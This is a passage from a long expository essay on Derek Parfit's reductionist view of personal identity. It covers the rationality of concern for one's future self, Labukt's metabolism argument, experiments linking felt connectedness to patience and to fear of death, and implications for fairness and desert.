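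There are two ways to explain why the act is wrong. The boy increases the total amount of suffering, which is wrong even though the suffering will be his own. Or he may have a special obligation to his later self, like a parent's to a child or a doctor's to a patient. What the woman should do with her pension could depend on which explanation is right. If she should reduce suffering wherever she can, she may have to give the money to someone poorer, but a special obligation to her later self could allow her to provide for her own old age first.

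Parfit accepted that his proposal strengthens the case for paternalism. Many people think adults have a right to make foolish choices that harm only themselves, but few think anyone has a right to do serious wrong. He also noted the familiar objections to paternalism that people learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders may not know which choices are mistakes.

Consent is a harder problem. A climber may accept the risk of a crippling fall, and we usually think her consent settles whether she wrongs anybody. If her later self is like another person, it is not clear that she can accept the risk on that person's behalf, and many ordinary adventures begin to look like wrongs. Parfit could answer that he condemned only great harms imposed for no good reason, and that climbing may be a good reason. But then the climber at thirty decides what counts as a good reason for risking an injury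 that her sixty-year-old self would have to live with.

### Projects, friendship and acting as one person

Other philosophers have looked for reasons for concern that do not depend on a further fact. John Perry finds such reasons in a person's projects. If the woman is writing a history of her town, she has a reason to protect the health and finances of the person who will wake up in her bed tomorrow with her notes and half-formed ideas.

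Perry's account explains a good deal of ordinary prudence, but it makes the future self valuable mainly as someone who will carry out one's present projects. Suppose the woman will finish her book at sixty and suffer a painful illness at eighty that interferes with nothing she now wants to achieve. On Perry's account, learning that she will be the patient gives her no more reason to prevent the pain than she would have if the patient were a stranger. Parfit counted Perry among the reductionists who accept something like the extreme claim.

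Jennifer Whiting compared concern for one's future self to concern for a friend. Caring about each other is part of what makes two people friends. In the same way, Whiting argued, people's concern for their future selves is part of the psychological continuity that makes them the same person over time, so the concern needs no earlier fact to justify it. The comparison explains concern about the illness at eighty, since we care about our friends' pain even when it does not affect our plans. It is less helpful with the boy who smokes, because he does not care about the man he will be at fifty-five, and people do not fail a friend by never forming the friendship.

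Christine Korsgaard argues that people have practical reasons to think of themselves as one agent over a lifetime, even if Parfit's metaphysics is right. At any one moment, a person has only one body, so if she wants both to go out and to stay at home, she has to decide as a single agent which to do, whether or not souls exist. Most of what people do also takes time. Nobody can train as a nurse or bring up a child without treating the person who will carry on next year as themselves.

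Korsgaard's argument is strongest when a person is already carrying out a plan. It is less clear how much weight it gives to a part of life that no present plan covers. The boy is already a single agent when he buys his cigarettes, and he can carry out all his plans without thinking about his lungs at fifty-five. Korsgaard can reply that he will have to live in that body and make his choices with it, but this only shows that the illness will constrain somebody's choices, which he may already know and not mind.

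### Why anticipation is the hardest part to keep

These accounts explain little about dread. The woman could take good care of her future self by regarding her as a colleague, a friend or a later stage of the same agent, without expecting to feel that person's toothache. Parfit suggested that perhaps only the further fact could justify anticipation, and that reductionists should perhaps stop anticipating their own pains, but he did not settle the question.

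Anticipation also doesn't follow psychological connectedness the way concern might. Bernard Williams imagined someone who learns that he will be tortured and that the torturer will first replace his memories with Napoleon's. As Sauchelli explains, Williams thought the news about the memories would be little comfort. The victim still dreads the torture, even though hardly any of his psychological connections will last until then.

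Another difficulty is how to anticipate a pain when there is no answer to the question of whose it will be. Williams thought that nobody could make sense of doing this, although it makes sense to dread a pain less when it is milder or less likely. His view fits the all-or-nothing view of survival that Parfit attributed to most people.

Parfit argued against this view by imagining a long row of switches. Each one replaces a few more of a person's cells with new cells modelled on someone else's, changing the body and the mind together. In Sauchelli's version, the other person is the actor Charlize Theron. After the first switch the original person plainly still exists, and after the last there is only a replica of Theron. It is hard to believe that any single switch, by replacing a few cells, ends one person's existence and begins another's. Parfit concluded that somewhere in the middle, the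 question of whether the original person still exists has no answer.

Even if he is right, a patient who is told that the surgeon will stop halfway, and that the person on the table will then be in agony, still doesn't know how to feel. She can decide how much she would pay to prevent the pain, because she can pay more or less depending on how much she cares. It is much less clear what it would mean to half expect to feel a pain that will certainly occur. If she has to give up anticipation, she may be left with the kind of concern a mother has for her child, which is still enough to make mothers take their children to the dentist.

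### From replicas to ordinary metabolism

Parfit's best-known test of what matters in survival is the teletransporter. A machine scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and carries on with the traveller's plans. In a second case, the scanner leaves the original alive but fatally damaged, so the dying traveller and the healthy replica both exist for a few days. Many people would say that the traveller dies in this case. Parfit thought that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, because psychological continuity matters whatever its cause.

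A defender of the extreme claim can accept this comparison but conclude the opposite, that ordinary survival is about as bad as being replaced by a replica. Labukt (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*. He argues that people should have little or no special concern for a replica because it contains none of their matter, and that the same applies to their future selves because ordinary metabolism gradually replaces their matter.

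Labukt tests the claim about replicas by imagining a truthful demon who will scan you harmlessly and build a replica of you on Mars. You must choose whether the original or the replica will be as happy as possible, and the other will be as miserable as possible. If your relation to the replica contained everything that matters, you would have no reason to prefer either outcome. Labukt thinks you have a clear reason to choose the happy life for the original.

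Robert Nozick thought that in such cases people should care fully about a replica if the original is gone, but only somewhat if the original is still alive, because what matters is being someone's closest continuer. Labukt responds with another offer from the demon. The scan will kill you in about a week, and the demon plans to torture your replica on Mars for a day, two weeks from now. If you let him torture you for a couple of hours now, he will torture the replica two days from now instead, while you are still alive. Labukt finds it absurd that, on Nozick's view, you would have a good selfish reason to accept, because the replica would not yet be your closest continuer when it was tortured.

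The rest of the argument tries to show that you have no more reason for special concern about the person you will be after a year of eating and breathing than about a replica. Suppose you are unconscious in a hospital bed. In a tenth of a second, surgeons could either dissolve your body in acid and build a copy in its place, or exchange your molecules one at a time for identical new ones. Labukt thinks that if the copy gives you no reason for special concern, the person left by the rapid exchange gives you none either. Keeping a random tenth of the old molecules would hardly help, and he sees no reason why it would help to spread the exchange over four months or to deliver the new molecules through a feeding tube.

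Metabolism does something like this to everybody. Most neurons last for most of a lifetime, but their molecules are replaced much sooner. Labukt cites studies of mice and rats in which the average brain protein had a half-life of about ten days, and a human study that implies about twenty. Fats in the brain generally last longer, and some proteins that may be important for memory are unusually durable, so he allows for a half-life of up to a few months. With a half-life of three months, about 6% of the original molecules would be left after a year. In the example of the boy who smokes, connectedness takes about twenty-six years to fall to 6%.

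If Labukt is right, people should have very little selfish concern about next year and practically none about the next decade. He compares accepting this to learning that one will die in a year or so. Some ordinary prudence would remain, because each person knows better than most others what will make their later self happy and is well placed to arrange it. People would probably also go on caring out of habit. Labukt finds the conclusion depressing and claims only that we should take it seriously.

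Parfit would reject the argument at the start, and he could use one of Labukt's own explanations to do so. Labukt suspects that people who feel safer with a gradual exchange are unconsciously imagining a soul that stays in place as long as the body doesn't change too abruptly. The same leftover belief in a soul could explain why people favour the original over the replica in the demon's first offer.

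For those who agree with Labukt about replicas, the weakest step in the argument is from replacing molecules in a tenth of a second to replacing them through ordinary metabolism. Jeff McMahan holds that the speed of replacement matters. Labukt replies with an infection that has two forms, one lasting twenty days with a molecular half-life of ten days, and the other lasting four days with a half-life of two. Either way, a quarter of the old molecules remain and you feel nothing except extra hunger. Hoping for the slower form does seem silly, but these speeds differ only by a factor of five, while an exchange lasting four months is about a hundred million times slower than one lasting a tenth of a second. During those months the brain thinks, sleeps and repairs itself, with new molecules working alongside old ones, and it can do hardly any of this in a tenth of a second. Someone who cares about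 a brain working continuously, and not about its particular atoms, therefore has a reason to treat the near-instant exchange differently from ordinary metabolism without believing in souls.

Labukt objects that no particular speed of replacement could plausibly mark the point where concern begins to fade. That is probably true, but no particular switch turns the patient into Charlize Theron either, and the first and last cases in that series are still very different. He also suggests that slow replacement might do a little damage that builds up over the years. It would if each replacement did some damage, but his opponents deny that it does.

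Labukt's best reply may be his example of humanoids whose bodies never replace any matter. They discover a treatment that would give them a metabolism like ours and make their old age somewhat healthier. Their philosophers would surely worry about metabolism more than we do, so we may be calm about it only because we are used to it. Labukt admits that the humanoids might equally be worried only because they are used to having none. The example weakens our confidence in both reactions, which is roughly what he wants, but it gives no independent reason to think that keeping the same atoms matters.

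### Experiments on expected change and patience

Psychologists have tested the more modest idea that people who expect to change are less willing to wait for benefits. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, approached 141 American students a week or two before they graduated. Some read that graduation radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that this identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. Each student then made several choices between a $120 gift certificate in a week and one worth up to $240 in a year, knowing that one student would receive a certificate they had chosen. Students who had read about change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait a year, compared with $51 for the others.

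Bartels and Urminsky ran another experiment, with 118 young adults, to test whether students who expected to change were less patient because they worried they would no longer like the shop. Half of the participants could wait until the certificate became usable to choose the retailer. Having this option made people more patient, but reading about change reduced their patience whether or not they had it.

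A further experiment gave everyone the same mixed evidence about whether identity is stable. Ninety-seven students then judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their own identity would stay the same over the next year. Ten reasons sound hard to find, so asking for ten was meant to make people doubt that their identity was stable. Students asked about ten reasons rated themselves as less connected to their future selves than those asked about two. They also chose to buy a laptop 1.8 months earlier on average, although its price was going to fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over the year. They valued money a year away at 48% of money now, compared with 65% in the two-reason group. When the researchers repeated the method online with 71 adults, the figures were 54% for the ten-reason group and 66% for the two-reason group, but they found no significant effect on choices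 about money a month away.

Bartels and Urminsky also looked at people whose beliefs they had not tried to change. Students rated how connected they felt to their future selves, and three weeks later 57 of them made choices about gift certificates. Those who felt more connected were more patient, with a correlation of 0.29. Five other measures, including impulsiveness and expected changes in taste, together explained 12% of the variation in patience, and adding connectedness raised this to 20%.

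The samples were small and the effects modest. Bartels and Urminsky mention that Shane Frederick found no correlation between connectedness and discounting in 2002. Even the students who read that their identities were fixed wanted $51 to wait for a $120 certificate, so most of their impatience must have come from something else. Nobody in these experiments became a reductionist, either. A person may believe in an immortal soul and still expect her personality to change after college. The results support the idea that expected change reduces patience, but the experiments did not test what happens when people stop believing in the further fact.

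Attempts to replicate work in this area have had mixed results. *To Know and to Care* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2015) reported that people spend less when they both feel connected to their future selves and think about what else the money could buy. FORRT's online register of replications lists a failed attempt to replicate this finding by Chandler and Kline Struhl in 2026. Reminding people of other uses for their money did make them less willing to buy, but how connected they felt to their future selves made no difference. This result counts against a claim closely related to the 2011 experiments, but the study did not repeat those experiments.

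Researchers have also tried to strengthen people's connection to their future selves, for example by having them write a letter to the person they will become. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two preregistered replications that cast doubt on earlier findings that such letters reduce delinquent decisions and risky investments. *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* reports a more hopeful result from an experiment at a Dutch music festival, but presents it only as a proof of principle.

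It is not always clear which belief these exercises are meant to change. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* describes a trial of a headset program and phone app intended partly to make people more aware that they themselves will suffer the later consequences of what they do now. That is a belief about identity, whereas the ratings in the 2011 experiments concerned how much of someone's character would survive. Either belief could make a person more prudent, so a successful exercise would not show that Relation R is what people care about.

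In a 2016 survey by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 6,394 adults rated how similar they expected to be in five years, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. The average was 68, but half the answers were 80 or above, and the most common answer was 100. People with higher ratings tended to be better off financially, but adjusting for factors such as age, income and saving habits removes about two-thirds of this link. People who are better off may also expect to stay the same because their lives are more secure.

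Felt connection seems to fade by a smaller percentage with each further year. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, asked 461 American adults about felt connection over distances of six months to ten years. A hyperbolic curve, which has this pattern, fitted their answers better than the exponential curve used in the example of the boy who smokes, which falls by the same percentage every year. If the boy's connections followed a simple hyperbolic curve, with 90% left after one year as before, about 18% would be left after forty years instead of 1.5%, though this extends the curve well beyond the distances in the study. The illness would then weigh about 3.7 units today against a pleasure of 1, so even a boy who discounted by connectedness would have reason to refuse the cigarettes.

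## Whether the view makes death less frightening

Unlike worry about old age, which is about experiences a person will have, the fear of death may be a fear of having no more experiences. Parfit reported in *Reasons and Persons* that becoming a reductionist had eased this fear as well. While he thought identity was what mattered, he had felt "imprisoned in myself". His life seemed like a glass tunnel that he was moving through faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared, other people seemed closer, and his own death seemed less bad.

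In his first article, from 1971, Parfit suggested that people find ageing and death more depressing because they believe that questions about their own identity must always have answers. Dancy (2020) quotes the article in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy.

Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, separates two claims that Parfit seems to have made together: that it would be rational to care less about death than we do, and that thinking about the philosophy will actually make us care less. Either claim could be true without the other, since people might find no comfort in a sound argument or take comfort in a false belief.

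### Death redescribed

In his reply to Gillett, Parfit began with people's belief that a specially intimate relation ties them to their own future experiences, and that death will take this relation away. But if reductionism is true, nobody ever has this relation, even to the person who will wake up in their bed tomorrow, so death can't take it away.

Death ends certain connections between experiences. Parfit therefore thought that instead of telling himself "I shall die", he should tell himself that after a certain time no experiences will be connected, in certain ways, to his present ones. "In this redescription", he wrote, "my death seems to disappear." Some looser connections continue after a person dies. In *Remembering Derek Parfit*, Srinivasan points out that other people will remember her after her death and may carry on some of her projects.

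Parfit did not expect this view to remove every reason for wanting to live. He distinguished direct concern, such as the dread of death itself, from derivative concern, which comes from caring about other things. A father who fears dying because his children are small has a derivative concern. Redescribing his death won't help him, because the children will still grow up without him.

Parfit took the argument to show that death is less bad than it seems, but he recognised that it could also support the gloomier conclusion that survival is less good than it seems. Labukt reached that conclusion by reasoning from metabolism. Wilkinson adds that if a life is a succession of selves, a person may feel that they face many deaths instead of one.

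Which conclusion is right depends partly on whether the connections that remain give people any reason for special concern about their futures. In *Survival by Redescription* (2019), Hummel argues that Parfit left this question open, since he thought both the extreme claim and the moderate claim were defensible. It is therefore unclear whether what remains of survival on the reductionist view is any better than death. Hummel accepts that Parfit's calmer attitude is rationally permissible, but he doubts that this is enough to console anyone. A frightened patient may agree that calm would be reasonable and still think her fear is reasonable too.

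According to Wilkinson, Hummel also complains that Parfit's redescription seems to treat language as more important than reality. This objection is awkward for Parfit, whose slogan was that reality matters, not how we describe it. Suppose a woman's holiday is cancelled, and a friend tells her that all that has happened is that none of next week's experiences on the beach will be connected to her present ones. This is true, but it is exactly what upset her. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought death is bad in the same way, because it deprives people of the good things more life would have given them.

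Parfit could reply that he was correcting a mistake about reality, not just describing death more gently. Someone who dreads the extinction of an inner self has a false belief, and giving up that belief may be a relief. But someone who wanted another thirty years of gardening and grandchildren hasn't made that mistake, and describing death differently doesn't reduce their loss.

If the moderate claim is true, the weakening of connectedness over time might make even this loss smaller. In the example of the boy who smokes, 90% of connections survive each year. At that rate, a person who dies today instead of in forty years loses forty years of life, but the loss comes to about nine years if each moment counts in proportion to its connectedness with today. The coming year, though, would still count for about 95% of its full value. Wilkinson suggests that people may mainly fear losing the near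 future, to which they are closely connected. Reductionism would then be more comforting to a healthy person thinking about dying some day than to a patient with a month to live.

### How long the effect lasted

Parfit's later remarks suggest that the effect faded and that he had to go back over the arguments to regain it. In 1987, three years after describing the glass tunnel, he wrote, "When I forget the arguments, my belief in the further fact returns". He said that convincing himself again "for a while stuns my direct concern", and he described a similar effect on his attitude to death.

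In 1995 Parfit told Cogito that it could seem very disturbing that he would not exist after a few more years. He then gave the same redescription and said that death did not seem so bad when described that way. Dancy, who met him regularly for several years to discuss philosophy, writes that Parfit found his view liberating and consoling, but Dancy's source for this is the 1984 book. Dancy also records that Parfit died suddenly in January 2017, so there is no further evidence from his last hours.

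All these reports come from Parfit himself. They make it likely that the arguments affected him, since he would hardly have admitted that the effect wore off if he only wanted to promote his theory. But they are much weaker evidence of a lasting change in how he felt when he wasn't thinking about personal identity.

### Having nothing to look forward to

Parfit's other argument about death concerns attitudes to time, and it doesn't depend on what a person is. He imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had already had a painful operation. A nurse tells him that either he suffered for ten hours yesterday and the surgeons made him forget it, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would much rather have suffered the ten hours, although his life would then contain more pain. He called this preference the bias towards the future, and thought that most people share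 it.

The preference doesn't depend on the amnesia. In a second version, he remembers being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has another to come. He would still prefer to have had the five hours.

Parfit argued against the obvious explanation that people care more about the future because they can affect it. He described a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon and can do nothing about it. The prisoner still dreads the torture, rather than treating it as if it were already in the past, and he will be greatly relieved when it is over.

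In the interview, Parfit applied this to ageing. People find it depressing to have less and less to look forward to, but this seems so bad only because they care more about the future than the past. He imagined someone who cares equally about both. On the last day of an eighty-year life, this person has nothing to look forward to and eighty years to look back on. On the first day it was the other way round, and he thinks neither position is worse. He might still wish his life were several centuries long, but he would not mind its shortness more as the end came closer.

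Parfit made an exception for plans, since nobody can plan to do something in the past. But he thought that the lack of further experiences is what disturbs people most about having nothing to look forward to, and that plans may succeed even after the planner dies.

A believer in souls could adopt this attitude to time, and a reductionist could lack it, as Parfit himself did. He wrote that he would react with complete indifference if someone reminded him of a month of agony ten years earlier that he had almost entirely forgotten. He reported that reductionism had changed his feelings about death, but he offered temporal neutrality mainly as an attitude that would help people if they had it. As Wilkinson notes, he wavered in 1984 over whether people ought to have it, and in 2011 he called it the most rational attitude. This was partly because he was inclined to think that time's passage is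 an illusion, in which case nothing about the past could justify caring less about it.

Even if he was right, the attitude would have drawbacks. Someone who had it would enjoy looking back on old pleasures, but would also be as upset by forgotten agonies as by agonies to come. Samuel Scheffler asks why someone who gets as much from past pleasures as from future ones would seek new ones, and what would happen to that person's wish to spend time with friends. Other philosophers doubt that a human being could become like this. Wilkinson knew of no study testing whether reducing people's bias towards the future makes them less afraid of death.

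Parfit's two arguments are also in some tension. If weak connectedness is a reason to care less about one's distant future, it seems an equally good reason to care less about one's distant past. A woman of eighty has few direct links to the child she once was, so much of the life she is supposed to enjoy looking back on may hardly feel like hers.

### Consoling the bereaved

Parfit also used the comparison between past and future to console other people. When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates lost her husband, Raymond Smith, in 2008, Parfit wrote to her, though he barely knew her. He said that when someone he loved died, it had helped him to think that she was no less real for being in the past, just as New Zealanders are no less real for being far away. Oates thought some people would find the letter unfeeling, even tactless, but that it was logical coming from a philosopher whose beliefs were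 his deepest self.

Wilkinson, a doctor and philosopher, thinks such consolation misses what grief is about. People grieve deeply even when death was a mercy for the person who died, so they can't be grieving only over the years that person lost. They have lost an ongoing relationship. A widow can phone a friend in New Zealand, but she can't ask her husband's advice or hear what he thinks of the news. Wilkinson compares the dead to passengers on a space probe who are out of radio contact and moving further away each day, as memories of them fade.

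Reductionism may help the bereaved even less than the thought about time does. It implies that no single lasting "him" was ever married to a single lasting "her", which could make a widow feel lonelier. If the view did reduce her pain, it might do so by weakening her attachment to her husband, and she may not want that kind of relief. Srinivasan, who knew and admired Parfit, thought he did not see that persons are irreplaceable individuals whose particularity is the basis of morality. Whether or not this is fair to his ethics, a widow misses her husband in particular, not a set of psychological connections that somebody else could supply.

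Parfit denied that grief is irrational just because it makes people unhappy. He quoted Hume's answer to someone who says that sorrow is fruitless: "Very true, and for that very reason I am sorry". A philosopher who wants to console the bereaved therefore has to show that their grief rests on a mistake, but most bereaved people are not mistaken about whether the person they lost will come back.

### Tibetan monastics and the fear of annihilation

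In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether denying a lasting self makes people less afraid of death. They compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, who had studied this denial for years, with lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online, most of whom were Christian or non-religious. They expected the monastics to be less afraid of death and more generous than the others. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

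A group of 520 people, 60 of them monastics, first rated their agreement with two statements about a core self that never changes. They also rated from 0 to 100 how connected they were to the person they would be in a week, a year and five years. Every monastic answered 0 for five years. In a largely similar group of 519, 95% of monastics ticked the absence of a lasting self as a reason not to fear death, compared with 45% of lay Tibetans and none of the American Christians.

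To measure fear, the researchers asked 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, to rate 31 statements about why dying a year from now would frighten them. Four of these concerned the annihilation of the self, including one that gave "the loss and destruction of the self" as the reason.

Finally, 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined having six months to live and one dose of medicine that would give them six months more. If they did not take it, a stranger with the same disease would get it. They made ten choices, with the stranger's gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years.

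| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Kept the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastic Tibetans | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |

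The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else, yet they were by far the most afraid of losing it. The scholars had said a good Buddhist should score about 2.23 on the measure of this fear. Most of the monastics also refused to give up six months of their own lives even to give a stranger more than five years.

Nichols and colleagues doubt that the sample was a fluke, because it came from two monasteries far apart and the medicine choices agreed with the ratings of fear. A bad translation is also unlikely to explain the result, since the lay Tibetans answered in the same language and had the lowest score. The medicine choices are harder to interpret. A monastic might keep the dose because he thinks he can do more good with six months than a randomly chosen stranger could do with five years. The choices were also hypothetical, and the monastics might choose differently with real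 medicine.

Across all 31 statements, the monastics were about as afraid of death as most of the other groups. But on the four statements about annihilation, they were more afraid than the other groups, even though this was the fear their doctrine should have eased most.

The study also doesn't show that denying the self makes people more afraid. The researchers compared groups without changing anyone's beliefs, and monastics differ from lay people in many other ways. Wilkinson suggests, for instance, that regular meditation on dying might make death more vivid to them. Lay Buddhists also tended to reject a core self, yet they were about as afraid of annihilation as the Americans, who mostly believed in one. If rejecting a core self were enough to raise or lower this fear, the two groups should have differed.

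Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believe the doctrine without having absorbed it. When people remember a first kiss, they feel that they were there, however much they have changed since, and imagining the future has a similar effect. The researchers think that this sense of being the same person persists no matter how much doctrine someone learns. They point to the autobiography of the Tibetan yogi Milarepa, who describes finding his mother's bones and being overcome with grief, and who writes about this as something that happened to him.

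This could explain why the monastics were no less afraid than other people, but not why they were more afraid. The researchers suggest that the doctrine may remove the belief that a self survives from one life to the next, while the sense of a self within this life remains. Death would then end the only self the monastics feel sure of, whereas Christians and Hindus expect their souls to go on.

The non-religious Americans are a problem for this suggestion. Many of them presumably have the same everyday sense of self and no firm belief in a soul that will outlive it, yet they scored only 3.33. The monastics also believed in life after death at least as much as the other religious groups did, so the explanation works only if they expect another life without feeling that they will be there for it. Their doctrine teaches something close to this, but the researchers did not ask whether the monastics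 felt this way, and they did not measure memory or foresight.

The study covered only one Buddhist tradition, and Wilkinson thinks it is worth repeating with other Buddhists and with non-Buddhists who deny the self. It also included no long-term meditators. Buddhist philosophers have long held that only prolonged meditation, not argument alone, can remove the instinctive sense of self, so experienced meditators might be much less afraid of death. But Parfit reached his view through argument, so the monastics in the study may be a better guide than lifelong meditators to what his readers can expect.

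## Fairness to others and responsibility for a past self

Parfit reported that other people seemed closer to him once he stopped believing in the further fact. He also thought reductionism gave everyone reasons to reconsider what they owe to others and what they deserve for things they did long ago. His discussion of fairness was a response to a common objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce the greatest total of benefits minus burdens.

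### Benefits that come to somebody else

In a case Parfit called the Child's Burden, we must decide whether to impose some hardship on a small boy. Suppose it lowers his wellbeing by 10 units. In one version he gains 15 units when he has grown up, and in the other his younger brother gains the 15 units instead. Utilitarians approve of the hardship in both versions, because total wellbeing rises by 5 units. Most people would accept it in the first version but call it unfair in the second. Parfit made the boy too young to take comfort in the thought of later benefits, so utilitarians can't explain the difference by saying that people bear hardships more easily when the hardships are for their own good.

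The American philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this rule from a single life to a whole society, as if one person's loss and another's gain happened to the same person. His objection relies on the separateness of persons, the fact that each person has their own life to lead. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier similarly argued that adding up benefits across humanity would make sense only if humanity were a "super-person".

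Parfit agreed that the brother's gain cannot compensate the boy, unless the boy loves him. But he thought Rawls and others had confused compensating for a burden with outweighing it. Compensation has to go to the person who bore the burden. A benefit outweighs a burden if we ought to provide the benefit even though it brings the burden, and this could be true whoever receives the benefit. So utilitarians can deny Rawls's conclusion without denying an obvious truth about compensation. This doesn't show that they are right, because someone may think the trade is wrong precisely because nobody compensates the boy.

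Parfit also denied that utilitarians have to treat humanity as one enormous person, since they might instead think that each person is less unified than most people believe. Suppose we can relieve suffering in only one of two countries, and we would relieve more of it in the country that was luckier in earlier centuries. Hardly anyone would choose to relieve less suffering to even out the two countries' histories. If a person's life is like the history of a nation, we might also stop trying to even out suffering between lives and relieve as much as we can.

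Someone could object that even if each life is less unified, the boundary between the two brothers is as deep as ever. Parfit replied that two people are separate just in the sense that they are not the same person, so if being the same person is a less deep fact, not being the same person must be less deep too. He later conceded that he had been vague about what "deep" means.

### Wider scope or less weight

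Reductionism could also lead away from utilitarianism. A small boy will share few memories, beliefs or desires with the man he becomes, so a reductionist may see them as somewhat like two people. It might then be unfair to burden the boy even for the man's benefit. Parfit called this giving principles of fairness a wider scope, since they would apply within a life as well as between lives. A reductionist who instead gives these principles less weight, because the boundaries between people matter less, moves closer to utilitarianism.

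Suppose a woman thinks that a benefit to someone else must be at least twice as large as the burden. She rejects the trade between the brothers because the benefit is 15 and she requires 20, but she accepts any net gain within one life. If reductionism only widens the scope of her principle, she might require at least 16 for the boy's adult self and reject both trades. If it only reduces the principle's weight, she might require just 14 for the brother and accept both. If it does both, she might require 18 for the brother and 16 for the adult self and reject both trades, or require 14 and 12 and accept both.

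Parfit's argument does not determine which numbers she should use. He concluded only that utilitarianism is more plausible than it would be if there were a further fact, and he left open whether the gain is large or small. If principles of fairness had no weight, their scope would make no difference and the utilitarian would be right, but Parfit thought it implausible, even for a reductionist, to give them no weight.

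Thomas Nagel thought that a theory of identity over time, such as reductionism, settles only the size of the units we should treat fairly, not how much fairness matters. Parfit answered that people often give a principle less weight when they change their minds about the facts behind it, and that Nagel had not shown why they couldn't do the same with fairness.

Parfit also considered a more extreme argument, which shrinks the units to single moments. Suppose Derek, the patient whose brain the surgeons divide, lived in luxury before the operation, and Lefty and Righty each get less than a fair share afterwards. If Derek is Righty, his earlier luxury makes up for this. Lefty remembers the luxury too, but someone who believes in a further fact can say that Lefty never enjoyed it and so has not been compensated. Reductionists deny that there is such a fact, so if they agree that compensation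 requires it, they have to conclude that nothing ever compensates anyone for what happens to them at another time. A mountain view could compensate a climber for the pain of a freezing wind felt at the same moment, but a hot bath afterwards could not. Fairness would then require giving priority to the worst experiences, whoever has them. In 1984 Parfit thought people could reasonably accept or reject this argument.

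### Defending the unity of a life

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, replies that the Lefty example shows only that compensation requires identity, whatever identity consists in. Someone who decides that continuity without branching is enough to make the boy and the man the same person can also decide that it is enough for the man's benefits to compensate the boy. Adams adds that Parfit's own views support this. If having a psychologically continuous successor is about as good as surviving, as Parfit thought, it is hard to see why benefits to the successor could not compensate someone for a burden they bear now.

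The comparison with nations is also a problem for the extreme argument. Hardly anyone thinks a nation is more than its people and territory, yet most think one nation can owe another compensation.

Adams also defends ordinary concern for whole lives, using an argument from Susan Wolf. Small children have only weak psychological connections to the adults they will become. If parents' love weakened along with those connections, that love would give them little reason to make a child practise reading for the sake of the future adult. But parents treat the child's whole life as a project, and the child learns to do the same. Adams thinks this gives us a strong presumption that caring about whole lives is rational, though he allows that a radically different way of living might be rational too.

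This explains why the boy's hardship seems acceptable when it benefits him later, since it serves the same project. His parents, however, have two sons and so two such projects. Adams's argument gives them a reason not to abandon fairness merely because they have become reductionists, but it doesn't establish how large a gain for one son would justify a loss for the other.

David Brink also defends separateness. Suikkanen groups him with Korsgaard and Simon Blackburn, who hold that something other than Relation R, such as agency, can unify a person. On this kind of view, the two brothers are separate because each makes and carries out his own decisions, and they would stay separate even if they came to share most of their beliefs and desires. This view fits adults better than it fits the Child's Burden, because a very young boy has hardly begun to make plans, so it is less clear that he and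 the man are already one agent.

*The Just Soul* (2014) argues that fairness does not depend on identity. It imagines two people who gradually become a day self and a night self within one person, and argues that they still count separately in morality. On this account, fairness depends on whether they are in the "circumstances of justice", roughly the conditions in which people with competing claims need fair terms. If that is right, fairness could apply within a life even where psychological connections are strong.

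Parfit did not pursue the argument for utilitarianism in his later book *On What Matters*. Suikkanen points out that Parfit never mentions personal identity there and defends two forms of contractualism, a kind of theory that philosophers usually think depends on the separateness of persons. Suikkanen argues that Parfit's versions don't depend on it.

### The prizewinner's confession

Reductionism may also affect what people deserve for their past actions. Parfit imagined a man of ninety, "one of the few rightful holders of the Nobel Peace Prize", who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thought the old man may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him psychologically to the youth who did it.

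The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid went further, holding that without a further fact nobody could be accountable for anything in the past. Parfit found that conclusion defensible in 1984, and Adams reports that Parfit later doubted whether anyone could defensibly deny it. The argument for it again uses Lefty, who seems innocent of Derek's crimes if he is not Derek, and Adams answers it as he answered the argument about compensation. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* examines the premise that people can deserve punishment only for what they themselves did. This premise may excuse Lefty but not the prizewinner, who is the same person as the youth by any ordinary standard.

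Parfit excused him on the grounds that desert comes in degrees. An accomplice who only kept watch deserves less punishment than one who planned the robbery, and Parfit compared a criminal's later self to an accomplice. Parfit answered the objection that it was "just as much his crime" by saying that all accomplices are equally accomplices, but some are more deeply involved than others.

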